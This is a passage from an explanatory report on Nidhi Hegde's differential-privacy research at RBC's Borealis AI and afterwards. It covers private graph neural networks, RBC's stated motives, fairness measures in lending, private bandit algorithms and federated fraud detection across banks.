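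Without a limit on links per node, the problem can be far worse. *Node Differential Privacy via Node-Stable Graph Projections* (2026) points out that one node can account for a large share of the data in a graph where most nodes have few links. In a bank's graph, such a node might be a large employer or a tax authority. The paper gives a way to trim a graph to a maximum number of links per node, so that removing one person has only a limited effect on the trimmed graph. Any node-private method that needs such a maximum can then use the trimmed graph.

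### The limit on private node embeddings

Xiang, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Preserving Node-level Privacy in Graph Neural Networks*, proved that private node embeddings cannot be both strongly private and very useful if privacy means node privacy. Suppose a graph has K classes of node, and a classifier working from private embeddings assigns the right proportion of nodes to a class. The share of nodes it puts in that class that really belong there is then at most

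(e^ε + δ(K − 1)) / (K − 1 + e^ε)

With ten classes, ε = 2 and a tiny δ, this is about 45%, because node privacy allows everything about a node to change. Its embedding must look much like that of any other node, including nodes from other classes.

Despite its title, the patent provides only edge privacy, so this limit does not apply to it. Changing one link leaves the rest of the graph unchanged, so embeddings can still differ greatly from one node to another. The limit would apply if a bank extended the method to protect whole customers while still producing an embedding for each. Xiang and colleagues avoid the limit by training on small pieces of the graph and adding noise to the updates, without releasing embeddings. On the Reddit data at ε = 2, their method reached an average precision of about 83% with one type of network, compared with a limit of about 16% for private embeddings.

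### Later ways of protecting links

One weakness of Private GraphSAGE is that it uses the links again in every epoch. *GAP* (Sajadmanesh, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2022) separates the work into three stages. The first learns to compress the features without using any links. The second adds up neighbours' embeddings with noise, once for each hop, and stores the results. The third trains a classifier on those results, which adds no privacy loss however long it runs. For two hops, GAP uses the links twice, whereas Private GraphSAGE uses samples of them in both passes of all 300 epochs on Cora. If the graph changes, though, GAP has to repeat the noisy stage to take account of the new links, which adds to the privacy loss.

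GAP also offered node privacy, but Xiang and colleagues found that the noise it added for this was too small by a factor of 2(D + 1), where D is the largest number of links a node can have. If D is 100, the noise should have been 202 times as large. The error doesn't affect GAP's edge privacy.

Using more hops requires more noise, which can make information from distant nodes useless. In *Convergent Privacy Framework with Contractive GNN Layers for Multi-hop Aggregations*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested GAP on chains of eight nodes where only the first node carried useful information. GAP eventually classified every node correctly without noise, but with noise it did little better than guessing, even at ε = 16 or 32. Their own method makes each layer shrink the differences between embeddings, so the effect of one link fades as it passes through the network. The total privacy loss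 then levels off instead of growing with every layer.

Sampling also remains difficult. Huang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Relational Learning with Entity-level Privacy Guarantees*, studied link-prediction models, which train on linked and unlinked pairs of people. The choice of unlinked pairs often depends on the linked ones, so the standard amplification theorems don't apply. They proved a replacement for the case where the two choices affect each other only through the number of pairs. Private GraphSAGE also samples in stages, since the seeds determine which neighbours it can reach, but the patent relies on the standard theorem.

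A privacy guarantee that holds for each link may not hide a network's overall structure. *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (2025) found that existing edge-privacy methods did not adequately protect against attackers who try to reconstruct the structure of the training graph.

*Privacy-Preserving GNN Inference on Financial Transaction Graphs via Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) describes a way for several banks to work together to look for money laundering. The banks encrypt the details of their transactions, and a central server classifies the transactions without decrypting them, taking as little as 5.3 seconds for each. But the server holds the links between accounts unencrypted, so its operator can see which accounts have dealt with each other.

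## How banking needs bore on the work, and where fairness and reliability stood

Neither privacy method from Hegde's time at Borealis AI has a published test on bank data, so the evidence that RBC's business shaped the work comes from what the bank said it wanted and the examples the researchers chose.

### What RBC wanted from the research

In the Winter 2020 issue of the Rotman School of Management's magazine, published at about the time Hegde left, Foteini Agrafioti, RBC's chief science officer and head of Borealis AI, explained why the bank invested in machine learning. RBC already used data to estimate risk and investigate fraud, so better machine learning was a natural investment. The bank also wanted intellectual property to stay competitive, and interesting jobs to keep Canadian computer scientists from moving to the United States. Borealis AI had about a hundred employees, most of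 them scientists. Agrafioti said the lab published the advances it made while working on RBC products because it believed in academic freedom.

A lab that attracts scientists with interesting work has a reason to let them pursue their own interests, and Hegde had published on privacy as early as 2012. Hegde's interests may therefore explain the choice of topic just as well as the bank's needs do.

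RBC had its own reasons to care about privacy. In an undated interview with RBC Borealis, the bank's chief privacy officer, Holly Shonaman, was asked whether regulation drove its approach and answered "Not at all". She said RBC paid attention to the rules, but its main concern was trust, because customers who don't trust a bank won't give it the data it needs. But RBC has to obey privacy law in any case, so it's hard to tell how much it would do for trust alone.

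Shonaman also said that RBC assesses the privacy risks of the whole process before launching a product. If it finds a risk, it may use differential privacy, give the model less information, or test whether the results could identify someone. Shonaman did not mention Hegde's team or say which products used differential privacy.

### How the two methods relate to banking

The graph patent has the clearer link to banking because it lists loans as sensitive information, along with voting patterns and personal relationships. Hegde and colleagues also argue that weak privacy limits the use of graph models on sensitive data, which would matter to a bank with a large network of transactions. Their main example, though, is a social network that recommends friends.

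The private Q-learning paper is further from banking. In its blog post about the paper, RBC Borealis mentioned financial markets only once, in a list of industries starting to use reinforcement learning. Its detailed examples were recommendations and a doctor trying one drug after another, and it also suggested marketing as a use. A bank could use the method to decide which offers to show its customers, but RBC Borealis didn't propose this in the post.

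RBC owns the graph patent, but whether the bank asked for either method can only be inferred. The recommendation example is closer to Hegde's earlier work on films than to anything Agrafioti described.

The lack of bank data in the experiments is only weak evidence against a banking purpose, since a bank can't easily publish its customers' records. Researchers also often start with simpler problems. Mitacs, a Canadian organisation that supports research with industry, lists a University of Alberta project with Borealis in which researchers planned to test their algorithms on board and video games before applying them to finance. The bank's needs may also have mattered more in the team's other, unnamed work for RBC.

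### A paper on many interacting agents

Another paper from these years, *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Poupart and colleagues, 2020), has a documented link to an RBC product, although it isn't about privacy. It studies programs that have to act among many others, as a trader does in a market. Hegde was one of its four authors.

Modelling every other trader separately soon becomes impractical. An existing shortcut, the *mean field* approximation, replaces them all with their average action. This works badly when the traders differ. If 50 are buying and 50 are selling, the average trader is half buying and half selling, which describes none of them. Subramanian and colleagues instead sort the others into types and average each type separately. In this example, two types would describe all 100 traders exactly. If the types aren't known in advance, the program has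 to infer them from behaviour. One of the paper's examples of this is stock trading, where some traders avoid risk and others seek it.

The researchers tested the method in simulated games. RBC Borealis' *About Aiden* page lists the paper among research related to Aiden, the bank's electronic trading system. Aiden uses reinforcement learning to carry out clients' orders, deciding how many shares to buy at each step within a time limit. It is unclear from the page whether Aiden uses the multi-type method. RBC received a US patent on the method on 10 June 2025, and Hegde is one of the four inventors.

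Hegde's profile at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, also lists a 2019 paper on large caching systems, presumably an outgrowth of the earlier telecommunications work. Hegde has no known public talks or panels from the Borealis years. Vahlis (2018), who was also at the lab, gave a talk called *Differential Privacy in the Real World* at the MLconf conference in San Francisco. Vahlis warned that models can memorise customers' data and described how companies were using differential privacy in their products.

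### What Hegde said after leaving

Hegde's known interviews about privacy and fairness all date from after the move to the University of Alberta. In June 2020, four months after arriving, Hegde told the university that the aim was to create algorithms that are "private and fair by design". Hegde also said working in industry had given "a practical perspective to work on real problems". That remark covered 17 years at several companies, mostly in France, so it is weak evidence about Borealis AI in particular.

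On a podcast, Hegde told a story from the Borealis years. According to the University of Alberta's *New podcast draws on U of A expertise* (2021), Hegde moved back to Canada in 2018 and could not get a house loan, despite working for a bank and having a good credit rating in Europe. Hegde's Canadian credit score was still that of the student who had left Edmonton in 1996. Hegde had to settle for a credit card with a first-time customer's limit. The article doesn't name the lender. Hegde blamed the decision on missing data and warned that such mistakes could be disastrous for other people.

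In *Meet Nidhi Hegde* (2024), an interview with the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), Hegde objected to treating privacy as something gained by giving up accuracy. "Maybe you should think of privacy as an objective itself," Hegde said, so that a model has to satisfy both privacy and accuracy goals. Designing for privacy from the start can reduce the loss of accuracy but can't always eliminate it, because some limits, such as the one on private node embeddings, apply to any design.

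Hegde also told Amii that differential privacy as first conceived "doesn't really apply anymore" to large language models, because they can memorise and repeat their training data and face different attacks. Hegde was interested in *machine unlearning* too, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model, and thought differential privacy might help with it. If one person's data barely affected the model, there should be little to remove. These remarks concern research in 2024, not the team's plans at Borealis AI.

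### Fairness in lending

In 2023, Hegde told the University of Alberta that fairness means similar outcomes for groups such as those defined by race or age, and that a model shouldn't be more accurate for the majority than for a minority. There are several ways to measure fairness, and they can conflict. An undated tutorial by RBC Borealis uses lending to explain two of them: *demographic parity*, which requires equal approval rates across groups, and *equal opportunity*, which requires this only among the people who would repay.

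Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each. In group A, 80 would repay, and in group B, 40 would. For simplicity, suppose the bank can tell which applicants would repay.

| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Approved among those who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 60 | 60 | A: 60 of 80 (75%); B: 40 of 40 (100%) |
| Equal opportunity | 60 | 30 | A: 60 of 80 (75%); B: 30 of 40 (75%) |

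Under demographic parity, the bank turns away 20 people in group A who would repay, while lending to 20 in group B who wouldn't. Equal opportunity avoids this, but approves group A twice as often. If past discrimination is the reason fewer people in group B can repay, equal opportunity carries that disadvantage forward. It is also harder to check, because a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

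Both measures require the bank to know which group each applicant belongs to. Deleting that information doesn't make the model fair, because other details can stand in for it. RBC Borealis gives the example of an address, which may be closely correlated with race. A bank that doesn't record race can therefore discriminate by race without being able to measure the discrimination. To check, it would have to collect or estimate personal information of the kind that privacy rules discourage it from holding. It could keep this information out of the lending model and use it only for audits, but it would still have to protect it.

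Differential privacy can also make the audit less accurate, especially for small groups. With a margin of 19 either way, as in the overdraft example, the approval rate in a group of 10,000 would be off by less than 0.2 percentage points. In a group of 50, it could be off by as much as 38 points, enough to hide serious discrimination or suggest it where there is none.

Agrafioti told the Rotman School of Management that bias was one of the biggest obstacles to using AI in financial services. Models trained on old lending decisions could repeat past discrimination, so the bank had to rule out bias and be able to explain each decision. But Hegde's team at Borealis AI has no known public fairness results, and neither privacy method addresses lending bias. If RBC's stated needs had determined all of the team's research, the team would probably have published some work on fairness, although a bank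 might well keep such work private.

Hegde's team has no known public results on reliability either, meaning whether a model keeps performing well when conditions change or someone tampers with its inputs. Other Borealis researchers did related work. For example, RBC Borealis lists a 2020 paper by Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor on reinforcement learning programs that consider their own uncertainty when seeking advice. Taylor also worked with Hegde on the multi-type paper, but Hegde did not co-write this one.

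### Private bandits

At the University of Alberta, Hegde continued to work on privacy in programs that learn from rewards. In 2022, Bingshan Hu and Hegde published *Near-optimal Thompson Sampling-based algorithms for differentially private stochastic bandits*. A *bandit* problem is a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a program repeatedly chooses from the same options and learns how good each one is. A bank might use a bandit algorithm to decide which of several offers to show each customer. The rewards would be the customers' responses, which need protection.

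In *Thompson sampling*, a standard way to choose among options, the program keeps a probability distribution over each option's average reward. It draws a random number from each distribution and takes the option with the highest draw. Options that look bad therefore get fewer tries, but the program doesn't abandon them too early. The program's *regret* is the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option.

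An earlier private version of Thompson sampling had more regret than necessary, as *Algorithms for Differentially Private Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) pointed out. Hu and Hegde gave two new versions. The better one forms its noisy averages from separate batches of responses and drops the old ones, so it doesn't keep paying a privacy cost for the same response. Over T choices, and up to a constant factor, its regret is at most the sum, over all the worse options, of

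log(T) / min(ε, Δ)

Here Δ is the gap between an option's average reward and the best option's. The result matches the known lower limit for private algorithms, so no private method can do better by more than a constant factor.

Suppose customers accept the best offer 30% of the time and another offer 20% of the time, so Δ = 0.1. At ε = 0.5, Δ is the smaller number, so privacy doesn't change the bound. At ε = 0.01, privacy makes the bound ten times larger. Strong privacy therefore adds little to the bound when the options are hard to tell apart, because the program needs many responses anyway.

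*Thompson Sampling Itself is Differentially Private* (2024), which cites Hu and Hegde, showed that the randomness in ordinary Thompson sampling provides some privacy protection without added noise.

### Detecting fraud across several banks

RBC Borealis has also continued to work on privacy, though there is no documented link between its recent projects and Hegde's methods. Its *Detecting Mule Account Fraud with Federated Learning* describes a project at the start of 2025 with the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, to detect *mule accounts*, which criminals use to move stolen money. In *federated learning*, each bank trains a model on its own customers' data and shares only the model's parameters. A server averages the parameters and sends the result back for another round of training, so the banks learn from each other without exchanging customer records.

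The team used a public set of simulated account applications, divided among five imaginary banks. It measured how much fraud each model caught while wrongly flagging 5% of honest applicants. Models trained by a single bank caught between 55% and 62%. Federated learning raised this by 2 to 7 percentage points, to between 59% and 66%. A 5% false alarm rate is still high, since it means flagging 50,000 of every million honest applicants. RBC Borealis warns that biased data could make such mistakes more common for some social groups. The published results show differences between banks but don't include error rates by group.

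Even when each bank keeps its own records, the shared model can still reveal something about them. Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, added differential privacy to reduce this risk. The researchers came from RBC, NVIDIA, J.P. Morgan, the Bank of New York and the security company DeepTempo. They simulated five banks, each with 200,000 payments and a different mix of fraud types.

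Without added noise, federated learning reached an average F1 score of 0.903 after 20 rounds, compared with 0.643 for banks working alone and 0.925 for a model trained on all the data together. Most of the gain came from types of fraud that a bank had not seen in its own data. In a run of 100 rounds, the score was 0.920 without noise, 0.879 at ε = 10 and 0.791 at ε = 1. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that real fraud is more complex than their simulation, and that they assumed every bank was honest.

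At ε = 10 the formal guarantee is very weak, since e^ε is about 22,000. It also covers a single payment rather than all of a customer's payments, so even at ε = 1, a customer with ten payments in the data would have a combined guarantee of only ε = 10.
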